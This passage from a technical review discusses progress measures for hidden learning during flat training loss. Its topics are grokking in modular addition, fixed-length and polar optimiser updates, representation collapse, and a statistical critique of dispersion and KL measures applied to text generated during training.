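The relevant weights therefore grow steadily while the loss barely changes. For a unit with a smooth activation and small weights, the part of the output that tracks a three-way product is proportional to $w_1w_2w_3$. When each of these weights has reached a tenth of its final size, that part has reached only a thousandth of its own. The distance the weights have moved is more sensitive, and the paper used it to follow the hidden progress. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) credits the paper with the term *progress measure*, meaning a quantity that improves smoothly before an abrupt change in performance.

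### Grokking and the two ablated losses

To look for progress measures in grokking, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which is clock arithmetic with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes over the training set), when it rose to nearly 100 percent.

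They then worked out the algorithm inside the trained network. It represents each number as an angle, $w_k a$ with $w_k=2\pi k/113$, and adds numbers by adding angles. The score it gives to a candidate answer $c$ is approximately

$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where $k$ runs over five *key frequencies* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 in their main network) and the $\alpha_k$ are constants. Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. One frequency alone would hardly separate that answer from its rivals, since for $k=14$ an answer that is too low by 8 still gets 0.998. Adding all five with equal weight gives 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for that rival.

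This formula explained 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed every other component of the scores, the loss fell by 70 percent. When they removed the directions that carry the key frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

They turned these removals into two progress measures. Both first use a two-dimensional Fourier transform to write the table of scores for all $113\times113$ pairs as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$.

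- For the *restricted loss*, keep the constant term and the waves that belong to the key frequencies, set all other waves to zero, transform back and compute the cross-entropy. The result is low if the network could manage with the general algorithm alone.
- For the *excluded loss*, delete only the waves at the key frequencies and compute the cross-entropy on the training pairs. Memorised answers should be spread over many waves, so this deletion hardly harms them, but it cripples a network that depends on the general algorithm.

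Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases on the basis of these measures.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

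A *circuit* is a set of weights that together carry out one computation. Training and held-out loss both stayed flat for 8,000 epochs while the network moved from memorised answers to the addition circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that held-out accuracy improved only after weight decay removed what was left of memorisation, which had added noise to the circuit's answers. Weight decay favours the circuit because it can fit the training data with smaller weights than memorisation requires. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks did not grok.

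The restricted and excluded losses can only be computed once the key frequencies are known, and Nanda and colleagues found these by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the usual procedure as working out the mechanism at the end of training and then scoring the earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no theory that predicts when the jump will come, so a measure that moves early cannot yet be used to forecast it.

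### A flat training loss when every answer is right

In those grokking runs, the training loss was already close to zero. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan asked in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* whether a network can also keep learning while its training cross-entropy stays flat well above zero.

This is possible because cross-entropy depends on confidence as well as correctness. Suppose a network choosing among 31 possible answers always gives the right one a probability of 5 percent and spreads the rest evenly, so that each wrong answer gets about 3.2 percent. It gets every question right, with a loss of 3.0. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of 90 percent has the same accuracy and a loss of 0.11. Once a network gets every training example right, further changes in the training loss reflect only changes in confidence. Without regularisation, the scores can keep growing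 and the loss keeps falling, but weight decay limits the scores and can make the loss level off above zero.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31, updating the hidden weights in steps of fixed length. Their update rule decomposes the gradient matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a strength (its singular value), and makes all the nonzero strengths equal. Strengths of 10 and 0.1, for example, both become $1/\sqrt2$, so the resulting matrix has length 1. Multiplying it by a learning rate of 0.03 gives a step of length 0.03, however small the gradient was. In plain gradient descent, the steps shrink with the gradient, so the weights change more slowly as the loss levels off.

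They followed the hidden features with two measures. The *Fourier fraction* is the share of the hidden activity that depends only on the sum $a+b$. If $h_m(a,b)$ is the activation of hidden unit $m$, $\bar h_m(a+b)$ its average over all pairs with the same sum modulo $p$, and $\bar h_m$ its overall average, then

$$A_H=\frac{\sum_m\sum_{a,b}\left(\bar h_m(a+b)-\bar h_m\right)^2}{\sum_m\sum_{a,b}\left(h_m(a,b)-\bar h_m\right)^2}.$$

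A unit that responds only when the sum is 5 scores 1. A unit that responds to $a$ alone scores 0, because each value of $a$ occurs exactly once among the pairs with a given sum. A random pattern of activity scores $1/(p+1)$ on average, or about 0.03 for $p=31$. Computing the fraction requires knowing the task's rule but doesn't require the finished network, which the restricted loss does.

For the other measure, the *refit*, they fitted a new output layer to the hidden activations at a given point in training. They fitted it by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) using only the training pairs, then tested it on the held-out pairs, without ever installing it in the network. If the refit is accurate when the network is not, the features already contain the information, but the network's own output layer is not yet using it properly.

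The choice of time window matters a great deal because researchers can usually find a flat stretch that suits their argument if the run is long enough. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used a set of development runs to choose their settings and a window from update 4,500 to 12,000. They fixed both before training 20 new networks with new starting weights and new random splits into 768 training and 193 held-out pairs.

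| Quantity, range over the 20 runs | Update 4,500 | Update 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Held-out accuracy | 0% | 91.7% to 98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018 to 0.020 | 0.115 to 0.116 |

Within the window, the highest training loss in each run was 6.3 to 7.8 percent above the lowest. The loss stayed near 1.5, so the networks typically gave the right answer a probability of about 22 percent. The refit reached 90 percent held-out accuracy by update 6,500 in every run, more than 3,000 updates before the networks themselves, which reached it between updates 9,631 and 11,665.

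The Fourier fraction rose mainly because other activity disappeared. The sum-related part grew by only 22 to 31 percent over the window, while the total variation in hidden activity fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. The refit's lead is also hard to attribute to better features alone, because the scale of the activations was changing and a fixed ridge penalty affects small activations more than large ones.

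The training loss had dipped to about 0.8 before update 2,000 and climbed back to about 1.5 by the time the window opened. Inside the window, it fell by 1.5 to 3.4 percent between the points where held-out accuracy passed 10 and 90 percent. To test whether held-out accuracy could recover without any such fall, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan preregistered a further test, modulo 23, that required 18 of 20 runs to pass, but only 10 did. A second preregistered test followed the recovery only as far as 50 percent accuracy, and all 20 runs passed. The well-supported finding is that the training loss showed very little sign of the recovery, not that it never moved.

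The effect was sensitive to the settings. One fixed recipe was tried on six primes from 11 to 29, and only for the prime 17 did most runs keep the loss flat over a common window. After tuning, 117 of 120 networks with three to five hidden layers, trained on arithmetic modulo 31, met a joint criterion of flat loss, changing features and recovery. No run met this criterion when the same recipe used a normalised gradient, which fixes the step length but preserves the relative strengths of the directions. Those networks still generalised, but their loss fell at the same time, so a fixed step length alone is not enough to keep the loss flat.

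In a one-block transformer, the training loss fell by 7 to 10 percent while held-out accuracy rose in all ten runs. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then added an output gain, a single number that multiplies all the scores, and let it decay slowly from 2 towards 1. Shrinking the gain makes the network less confident without changing which answer scores highest. With this change, the training loss rose by a median of 33 percent while held-out accuracy climbed to at least 99.9 percent. Because they added the gain to push the loss up, these runs don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, but they do show that the training loss can rise substantially while held-out accuracy improves.

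In the transformer, the refit also fell behind the network instead of leading it, reaching 50 percent accuracy a median of 1,200 updates later. The refit treated all 56 frequencies equally, while the network's features at that point carried only 7 to 13 of them. A refit limited to the eight strongest frequencies in the training data reached 50 percent accuracy a median of 700 updates before the network. Whether a refit detects progress early therefore depends on whether its form suits the solution the network is learning.

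### What the theorems assume

*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* also proves that a flat loss and a full recovery can occur together in a network with one hidden layer. The proofs require the same fixed-length updates, no weight decay on the output layer, and starting weights close to a specially constructed set of values.

One theorem concerns a structured training set made up of the pairs whose difference $b-a$ is a nonzero square modulo $p$, just under half of all pairs. It requires $p$ to be a prime of at least 101 and the network to have at least $p(p^2+3)/2$ hidden units, or 515,302 for $p=101$. Throughout the run, the network classifies every training pair correctly and the loss stays within 0.0201 of $\log p$, the loss from a uniform guess. Over the same run, held-out accuracy goes from zero to one and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998.

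In the construction, some hidden units are active only on held-out pairs, where they push the output toward wrong answers. As their weights decay, a fixed core of other units begins to determine the output on these pairs, and the answers become correct. The training loss is unaffected because the decaying units output zero on every training pair.

In the theorem for random training sets, each pair is included with probability 0.8. The theorem holds for all sufficiently large primes $p$ and a network with $p^2(p-1)^2$ hidden units. The loss stays within 5 percent of a chosen positive level, which can be arbitrarily low. The refit is accurate from the first update, but the network becomes accurate only at the end. Neither theorem shows that training from ordinary random weights reaches the constructed region, so the evidence for ordinary starting points is experimental.

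### A loss that oscillates while the features improve

Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, examined more closely how such updates affect the loss. A *polar update* equalises the strengths of the gradient's directions. It is the idealised form of Muon, an optimiser that applies an approximate polar update to a running average of gradients.

Two dimensions are enough to see the mechanism. Let the loss be $\mu_1z_1^2+\mu_2z_2^2$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the remaining errors and $\mu_1$ is much larger than $\mu_2$. Suppose every step has length $\eta$ and points down the gradient, which is almost entirely along $z_1$. If $z_1$ is $\eta/2$, the next step takes it to $-\eta/2$, the one after that takes it back, and the loss cannot fall below $\mu_1\eta^2/4$. The other error shrinks slowly throughout:

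$$z_2\;\to\;\left(1-\frac{2\mu_2}{\mu_1}\right)z_2.$$

With $\eta=0.3$, $\mu_1=1$ and $\mu_2=0.001$, the loss floor is 0.0225. An error of $z_2=1$ adds only 0.001 to the loss and takes about 500 steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7. Over those steps the solution improves substantially while the loss changes by less than 5 percent. Plain gradient descent with a suitable step size would reach zero loss on the same problem, so the plateau comes from the optimiser.

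Kumar then turned to networks, using a *teacher–student* setup in which one network learns to imitate another. The teacher's output depends on only a few directions in a 100-dimensional input space, and these directions are the known solution. To find the directions the student depends on, Kumar averaged the outer product of its input gradient with itself,

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_xf(x_i)\,\nabla_xf(x_i)^\top,$$

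and took the leading eigenvectors of $G$. The squared cosine of the angle between these and the teacher's directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Across 33 teacher configurations, the loss soon began to alternate between a higher and a lower value at successive steps, and this continued for thousands of steps. In the main examples, its average over two steps stayed flat or rose while the student's directions turned towards the teacher's. Over the second half of training, the worst-aligned direction was still improving in 29 configurations and had already settled in the other four. The recovery was not always complete, and in three configurations with at least 16 teacher directions, the squared cosine of the worst-aligned direction ended below 0.2.

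To check that the directions were useful, Kumar projected the student's hidden weights onto its own leading directions and fitted a new output layer. In the six cleanest configurations, the student's training loss was 5 to 11 times higher before these changes than after. The projection also changes the features, so the gap cannot be attributed to the old output layer alone.

Kumar also proved a version of the result for an infinitely wide network with a small output layer. Under conditions on the dimensions and the starting weights, the student's leading directions match the teacher's exactly while the loss is still within 1 percent of its initial value, and the loss drops later.

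The most direct evidence about why the loss stalled comes from an intervention on deeper networks. Kumar trained the first layer with polar updates and froze the rest. At depths of 4, 8, 16 and 24 layers, the two-step average of the loss stayed within 5 percent in almost all runs, while the squared cosine of the worst-aligned direction rose by 0.38 to 0.53. In eight-layer networks, also training the later layers, with smaller steps than the first, lowered the loss by 8 to 14 percent. Freezing the later layers at step 500 started a plateau, and unfreezing them ended one. On this evidence, the loss stalled because the later layers were not adapting to the features the first layer was learning.

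The result depends heavily on the exact update rule. In the deep networks, the approximation used in practical Muon and the momentum settings Kumar tried both disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving features. Training the first layer with Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, or with plain gradient descent lowered the loss instead of holding it at a floor. Kumar also used the full training set at every step, whereas language-model training uses small random batches. Kumar leaves open whether such measures would be informative in practical Muon training at scale.

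### Repetition and collapse during a plateau

Gopalani and Hu trained a transformer to add neighbouring numbers, using newly generated examples at every training step. Unlike a grokking network, it had no fixed training set to memorise, and its training and test losses were practically the same. Its progress during the loss plateau was therefore on the task itself.

The network also had early partial success on the other tasks, as it did when copying the first number. It got the final carry right when adding numbers of up to four digits, and it produced the right numbers in the wrong order when asked to rearrange a list according to a given permutation. Measuring the loss separately at each output position would reveal that the network was copying the first number and getting the carry right.

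Gopalani and Hu measured repetition as the share of output tokens that are identical to the next one. This share is about 6 percent in correct answers to the neighbouring-sums task, but it reached about 80 percent in the network's output early in the plateau. They call this tendency *repetition bias*. Hidden states at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity that peaked at about 0.95, which they call *representation collapse*. Nearly parallel hidden states give the output layer little information for distinguishing positions, so the collapse is consistent with the repetition.

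In a running-total task designed so that no two neighbouring answers are equal, the network still repeated tokens, though not back to back. It used only a few distinct tokens per sequence, so the entropy of its output was far below that of the correct answers. Gopalani and Hu suspect that networks repeat tokens because repetition is easy to learn. When they made the correct answer a repetition of the first input number, the loss had no noticeable plateau.

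To track how attention moved, they computed the share of total attention, in absolute value, that falls on the positions relevant to each answer. This share rose smoothly from near 0 to near 0.8. Computing it also requires the known solution, which specifies the relevant positions.

Their interventions link attention to both the collapse and the length of the plateau. Multiplying attention to the relevant positions by 10 from the start reduced the peak similarity of the hidden states from about 0.95 to about 0.6. Starting the multiplication at step 25, 50 or 75 made the similarity drop immediately. Using trained attention and embedding weights together had removed the plateau, but fixing only the embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens and positions) and the output layer at their trained values did not. The plateau in this task therefore occurred partly because the model was slow to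 learn which positions to attend to, though it is not known why this learning is slow.

Gopalani and Hu then looked for the same symptoms in language models. They had early checkpoints of four Pythia models (14 million to 2.8 billion parameters) generate eight tokens for each of 100 school science questions. The average similarity between hidden states rose from 0.4 to 0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. Many outputs were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step 600.

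These checks show that the symptoms occur in real pretraining, but not that they have the same cause there. Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on attention in Pythia or OLMo-2, and nobody knows exactly which positions a model should attend to in ordinary text. A simpler possible explanation is that the models had learned only which tokens are common. A model that ignores context in this way would make nearly the same prediction everywhere, so its hidden states could be nearly parallel, and it would repeat its top choice under greedy decoding.

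### From arithmetic to language

When the solution is known, researchers can distinguish useful change in the hidden features from drift. Kumar could check whether the student was turning towards the teacher, and Gopalani and Hu could strengthen exactly the attention that the task required and see the plateau shorten. Researchers who see features change in a language model usually have no target to compare them with.

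Nanda and colleagues say that working out the solution their small network learned took significant manual effort, and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. Larger models use many more circuits, which may develop at the same time. *A Toy Model of Universality* likewise says that Fourier transforms are elegant but specific to modular addition.

The explanation for a flat loss in modular addition also applies poorly to language. The training loss on modular addition stopped tracking correctness because the network got every training example right. Text rarely has only one possible next token, and a model that sees most passages only once or a few times never gets them all right. Its loss on new text still reflects prediction errors as well as confidence. Fine-tuning on a small set of question-and-answer pairs, repeated many times, would be more similar to modular addition.

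The refit is easier to apply to other tasks than the Fourier measures are, because it requires labels but not a known algorithm. At each checkpoint of a language model, a researcher could fit a small readout that predicts, say, the grammatical subject of a sentence from the hidden states. If the readout's accuracy on new sentences rose before the model's own predictions improved, that would be evidence of hidden progress. The absence of such a rise would be weaker evidence against it, since in the modular-addition transformers the ordinary refit was still less accurate than the network when the network had reached 50 percent accuracy.

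## An experiment on generated text with dispersion, vocabulary counts and KL divergence

When a model generates ordinary text, a researcher can count how many of its words are real, even though there is no known solution to score a checkpoint against. Hong and Hong used such counts to follow the training of a small model in a paper they posted on 16 November 2025. They report that several statistics of the model's text changed together within about 20 training steps, while the loss curve stayed smooth.

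### From characters to counts

Their model is a transformer with eight layers and about 3.6 million parameters. It has a vocabulary of 65 single-character tokens and predicts each character from up to 128 characters before it. They trained it with five seeds on Tiny Shakespeare, a text of about 1.1 million characters, and followed it from step 0 to step 599.

The paper uses "step" and "epoch" for the same axis. In the usual sense of the word, 230 epochs would cover about 250 million characters. A model trained on that much text would be unlikely to still write one- and two-letter fragments, so the unit is more likely a single weight update or a small group of updates.

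At each checkpoint, Hong and Hong generated 30,000 characters. They split the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks, then labelled a word *correct* if it occurs in the training corpus and *incorrect* if it doesn't. They counted the distinct correct words and the distinct incorrect words, and computed the average length of the correct ones.

Short strings easily count as correct under this rule. They report that the correct words at step 150 tended to be isolated letters and punctuation marks. If they split the corpus in the same way, a contraction such as "o'er" would also have added "o" and "er" to the list of correct words.

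For the other measures, they divided the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and the incorrect words in each window. The *index of dispersion* of such a count is its variance divided by its mean,

$$D=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

If four windows each contain 5 correct words, their dispersion is 0. If they contain 0, 10, 0 and 10 correct words, the mean is still 5, but the variance is 25 and the dispersion is 5.

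The benchmark is the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a window when they are independent and individually rare:

$$P(N=n)=\frac{\lambda^n e^{-\lambda}}{n!}.$$

The Poisson distribution's mean and variance both equal $\lambda$, so its dispersion is 1. Counts with a dispersion below 1 are *sub-Poisson*, meaning they are more even than Poisson counts, and counts with a dispersion above 1 are clustered.

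Dispersion depends only on the mean and variance of the word counts. To compare the whole shape, Hong and Hong also computed the KL divergence from the observed histogram of counts to a Poisson distribution with the same mean. Neither the histogram nor the Poisson distribution is the model's distribution over next characters, so this divergence has no direct connection with the loss or with the KL divergence between two checkpoints.

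### The changes around step 240

Hong and Hong divide training into three stages, with the change centred on steps 230 to 250.

| Measure | Before step 230 | Steps 230 to 250 | After step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion of correct words | near 1 | returns briefly to about 1 | settles below 1 |
| Dispersion of incorrect words | below 1 | moves towards 1 | near 1 |
| KL from Poisson, correct words | low | rises sharply | stays high |
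| KL from Poisson, incorrect words | high | falls | near 0 |
| Distinct incorrect words | roughly level | reach a peak | decline |
| Average length of correct words | about 1.5 characters | rises steeply | about 2.5 characters |

At step 150, the most frequent words were mostly single characters and malformed pairs. By step 250, "to", "is" and "my" had appeared among the errors, and by step 350 "you", "the" and "and" were at the top of the list. At step 500, the list was mostly real words.

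Hong and Hong also tracked how the word "you" formed during training. Early on, the model often wrote "y" on its own, then for a while "yo" as well. Near the transition, the count of "you" rose along an S-shaped curve while the counts of "y" and "yo" fell. Hong and Hong interpret this as fragments combining into a stable word. More broadly, they think the model explores wrong combinations before settling on valid ones, and they compare the temporary growth in wrong forms to a physical system crossing an energy barrier in a first-order phase transition.

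The paper is inconsistent about when the transition happens. Its summary puts every change between steps 230 and 250, but the paper also describes step 300 as still approaching the transition and step 350 as the checkpoint where the dispersion and KL curves turn. The number of distinct correct words grows fastest between steps 250 and 400. Changes spread over 150 steps of a 600-step run would be weaker evidence of one coordinated event than changes within 20 steps.

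### Two counts that add up to 21

The test below is an original calculation, not one of Hong and Hong's results. It measures how much of the table above would appear if the share of correct words rose with no other change in how the model arranges its words.

Suppose that every window holds exactly 21 words, as their description implies. A window with $C$ correct words then has $21-C$ incorrect ones. The two counts always have the same variance, because subtracting a quantity from a constant reverses its distribution without widening it. Only the means differ, so

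$$\frac{D_{\text{correct}}}{D_{\text{incorrect}}}=\frac{\mu_{\text{incorrect}}}{\mu_{\text{correct}}}.$$

This holds for any text. If 10 percent of the words are correct, the dispersion of correct words is nine times that of incorrect words, and at 90 percent the ratio is reversed. The two curves must cross at 50 percent. Either dispersion can be calculated from the other and the share of correct words, so the mirror-image movement of the curves follows from the counting and is not a second piece of evidence.

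The same relation helps to date the swap. According to Hong and Hong, correct words were still near Poisson at step 300, 50 steps after the reported transition, while incorrect words were clearly sub-Poisson. This is possible only if most words were still incorrect, which would mean that the two dispersions had not yet crossed.

To get actual values for the dispersions, assume that each word is correct with probability $p$, independently of its neighbours. The number of correct words in a window then follows a binomial distribution, with mean $21p$ and variance $21p(1-p)$. Dividing one by the other gives

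$$D_{\text{correct}}=1-p,\qquad D_{\text{incorrect}}=p.$$

| Share correct, $p$ | Mean correct words per window | Dispersion, correct | Dispersion, incorrect | KL from Poisson, correct (nats) | KL from Poisson, incorrect (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 10.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 19.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 20.79 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.89 | 0.00003 |

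As $p$ approaches 1, every window holds 21 correct words and the KL divergence approaches $21-21\log 21+\log 21!$, which is about 2.45 nats. The binomial case is well studied. Adell, Lekuona and Yu (2010), in *Sharp Bounds on the Entropy of the Poisson Law and Related Quantities*, give an exact formula for this divergence and an approximation for windows of $n$ words:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx-\frac{p+\log(1-p)}{2}+\frac{p^2}{12(1-p)n}.$$

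For 21 words and $p=0.5$ the approximation gives 0.099. At $p=0.95$ it gives 1.09, slightly below the exact value in the table.

In the top row, as in Hong and Hong's results before the transition, correct words are near Poisson with a low KL divergence, and incorrect words are sub-Poisson with a high one. The lower rows have the features they report after the transition. Rising accuracy alone therefore produces the swap in both measures, in a text where no word influences any other.

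They attribute the early low dispersion of incorrect words to repetition, saying that fragments such as "th" and "yo" recurred in clusters. But by their own definitions, clustering raises the dispersion above 1. The binomial model explains the narrow histograms more simply. When 90 percent of words are incorrect, about 95 percent of windows contain between 17 and 21 incorrect words, so the counts vary little. Counts of correct words also vary little late in training, without the model having learned to space them evenly.

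The underlying problem is the use of the Poisson distribution as the benchmark. One condition for the Poisson approximation, according to *Entropy and the Law of Small Numbers*, is that each event is improbable. Correct words no longer meet this condition once they are common. For a mean of 19.95, the Poisson distribution puts about 35 percent of its probability on counts above 21, which are impossible in a window of 21 words. A departure from Poisson is then not evidence of structure in the text.

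Neuroscientists have run into a related difficulty when using the index of dispersion, which they call the Fano factor, to measure how irregularly a nerve cell fires electrical pulses. Rajdl, Lansky and Kostal (2020) show in *Fano Factor*, using simulated pulses, that speeding up or slowing down the same sequence changes the value measured in a fixed window. They warn that careless use can lead to wrong conclusions, and they recommend comparing recordings in windows with the same expected number of pulses.

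For words in a fixed window, the equivalent correction is to divide the dispersion of correct words by $1-p$. If the labels are independent, the result is 1 at every accuracy $p$. Any movement away from 1 shows a change in how correct words are arranged.

None of this shows how quickly $p$ rose, and the paper's text doesn't report the share of correct words at any checkpoint. If that share went from 10 to 90 percent within 20 steps, the rise would itself be a transition. The dispersion and KL curves would show this rise in different units, and they would turn at the same time because both depend on $p$.

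### Dispersion near 1 in the middle of training

The binomial model does not reproduce all of the paper's results. If accuracy rises steadily, the dispersion of correct words should fall steadily, but Hong and Hong report that it returned to about 1 during the transition and that the KL divergence peaked at the same time.

Chance is unlikely to explain a large return. If a word averages 2.5 letters plus one separator, 30,000 characters make about 400 windows. For $n$ independent Poisson counts, the measured dispersion approximately follows a gamma distribution with shape $(n-1)/2$ and scale $2/(n-1)$. *A unifying model for microRNA-guided silencing of messenger RNAs*, a study of single molecules, used this formula for its confidence intervals. With 400 windows, 95 percent of measured values fall between 0.87 and 1.14, and averaging over five seeds narrows the range to about 0.94 to 1.06.

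A single run therefore can't distinguish a dispersion of 0.9, the binomial value at $p=0.1$, from the Poisson value of 1. But at $p=0.5$, independent labels give a dispersion of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.035, so a return to 1 would be a change of about 14 standard errors, provided that the windows are independent.

A weak tendency for words in the same window to share a label would be enough. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the labels of any two words in a window. The variance of the count is then larger than the binomial variance by a factor that grows with the number of words $n$, as set out in *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios*:

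$$\mathrm{Var}(C)=np(1-p)\left[1+(n-1)\rho\right].$$

For 21 words, the dispersion of correct words becomes

$$D_{\text{correct}}=(1-p)(1+20\rho).$$

At $p=0.5$, a correlation of 0.05 gives a dispersion of $0.5\times2=1$. This dependence is slight, since knowing that one word is correct raises the chance that another word in its window is correct only from 50 to 52.5 percent. The same dispersion would result if accuracy varied between windows with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. At lower accuracy, a dispersion of 1 requires less correlation, only 0.02 at $p=0.3$.

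Such a correlation could easily arise halfway through learning. The model predicts each character from its own earlier output, so one malformed stretch may make another more likely, and a run of real words may lead to more real words. That would be a change in how the text is arranged, beyond the rise in accuracy, and it is the most interesting possibility the experiment raises.

The reported KL peak is harder to explain in this way. With $p=0.5$, a correlation of 0.05 and accuracies that vary between windows according to a beta distribution, the KL divergence from Poisson is only about 0.01 nats, against 0.10 for independent labels. The correlation widens the count distribution until it resembles a Poisson distribution, so the KL divergence should dip when the dispersion returns to 1. (Even a perfectly Poisson sample of 400 windows would measure about 0.02 to 0.03 nats, because a finite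 histogram never matches its source exactly.)

Counts with an unusual distribution can have a dispersion of 1 and still have a high KL divergence from Poisson. Suppose half the windows contain 6 correct words and the other half 12. The mean and the variance are both 9, so the dispersion is 1, but the KL divergence is 1.8 nats. Text made of a few long repeating passages could produce counts like these. The mean dispersion across seeds could also be 1 without any single run having that value, if some runs are above 1 and others below.

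It is also uncertain whether the KL divergence peaked. In the detailed results for correct words, Hong and Hong describe a sharp rise after which it stays high, as the binomial model predicts for rising accuracy, but in their summary and discussion they describe a peak. A decline after a peak would need a further explanation.

Changing the window length would help distinguish these cases. With independent labels at $p=0.5$, the dispersion is 0.5 for any window length. If every pair of labels in the window has a correlation of 0.05, the dispersion is 1 for 21-word windows and about 1.5 for 42-word windows.

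In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated text with public Pythia models, replaced each word with its part of speech, and counted the proper nouns among the first $N$ tags. Their *integrated correlation* is the variance of this count divided by $N$. It stays constant as $N$ increases if the tags are independent, but grows if distant tags remain correlated.

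For the fully trained model with 160 million parameters, the measure grew in proportion to $N$ at sampling temperatures below about 1 and levelled off at higher temperatures. Nakaishi and colleagues then examined earlier checkpoints at a temperature of 0.6. The measure was almost independent of $N$ up to step 64, but grew with $N$ from step 128. They used 10,000 sequences for each length and temperature, whereas Hong and Hong used one block of 30,000 characters for each seed and checkpoint.

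Their results also show why independence is only a baseline for real text. At a temperature of 1, correlations between proper nouns in the trained model's output decayed very slowly, roughly as the distance to the power of −0.2. Correct and incorrect spellings may not behave like parts of speech, but some correlation between neighbouring words would be unsurprising at any stage of training. A rise and fall in that correlation within 20 steps would be more informative than its presence alone.

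### Greedy decoding as a hidden threshold

The method used to sample text from a model can create a sudden change in the text, and Hong and Hong do not make clear which method they used. They give their settings as temperature 1.0 and "greedy top-1 unless otherwise noted", which are two different procedures. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that sampling at temperature 1 draws from the model's probabilities unchanged, while greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature has no effect on the greedy choice, because dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order.

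The decoding method affects how abruptly "you" appears in the generated text. Suppose that after "yo" the model gives "u" a probability of 0.49 and a space 0.51, and that a little more training reverses the two. Under greedy decoding, the model goes from always writing "yo" in that context to always writing "you". Under sampling at temperature 1, the share of "you" rises only from 49 to 51 percent. The loss on "u" falls by 0.04 nats in either case. Greedy decoding would therefore turn a smooth change in probabilities into an S-shaped rise in "you" and a matching fall in "yo", somewhat spread out because different contexts cross the threshold at different steps.

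*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same sensitivity with a recipe that breaks off after "sugar, flour, and". If "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a hardware rounding error can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then diverge. A small update to the weights can have the same effect.

Greedy decoding can also conceal progress, because the output stays the same when a correct answer rises from 1 percent to 20 percent probability without becoming the top choice. Joshi and colleagues report abilities that seemed absent under greedy decoding, but whose success rate rose abruptly with model size when they sampled many answers. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), four small models solved most instances of two difficult tasks at least once when given up to 10,000 random attempts per instance.

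Greedy decoding also tends to produce text that loops. Once the same 128 characters recur, a greedily decoded model with a context of 128 characters must repeat itself exactly, forever. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) counted loops in a task where a model keeps returning to the same decision point, and found an average of 11.84 under greedy decoding and about 2.1 at the positive temperatures tested. In a looping text, 400 windows are mostly copies of one another, so the sampling errors calculated above would be far too small.

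Whether greedy text gets stuck can depend on whether the most probable token after a given token is that same token again. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly added the most probable next token given the latest two. In 8 of 17 models, at least 30 percent of the starts ended in one token repeated forever, and at least 30 percent led to the same final token. The two largest GPT-Neo models reached line breaks at least as often as most of the Pythia models, but rarely got stuck repeating them. The difference was whether the most probable token after a line break was another line break. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, no start in four of six models ended in a single repeated token. Hong and Hong's model used up to 128 characters of context, so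 its loops, if it had any, would probably have been longer and more varied.

Hong and Hong's descriptions of the generated text give conflicting evidence about which procedure they used. An untrained model gives all 65 characters similar probabilities, so sampling at temperature 1 would produce random strings at step 0. They instead describe repetitive short fragments, which suggests greedy decoding. By step 500, however, they describe word frequencies that reflect those of the corpus, which sampling at temperature 1 would produce but a greedy loop would not.

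Decoding settings can also determine whether a change during training is visible. Nakaishi and colleagues found that, at a temperature of 0.6, the number of different repetition periods in Pythia's text began to grow with text length around step 1,000, well after the growth in long-range correlations at step 128. When they sampled from the same checkpoints at high temperatures, the analysis of periods showed nothing notable at any step.

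Sampling at a low temperature can exaggerate an intermediate stage of training, as it did in that study. Around step 32, low-temperature text was mostly simple repetition such as "the the the", a more extreme form of the repetition that other researchers saw in early greedy output. When Nakaishi and colleagues scored real text with the low-temperature distribution, its perplexity was higher at that stage than before training. At temperature 1, where the score is the model's ordinary loss, the model matched real text best at the end of training.

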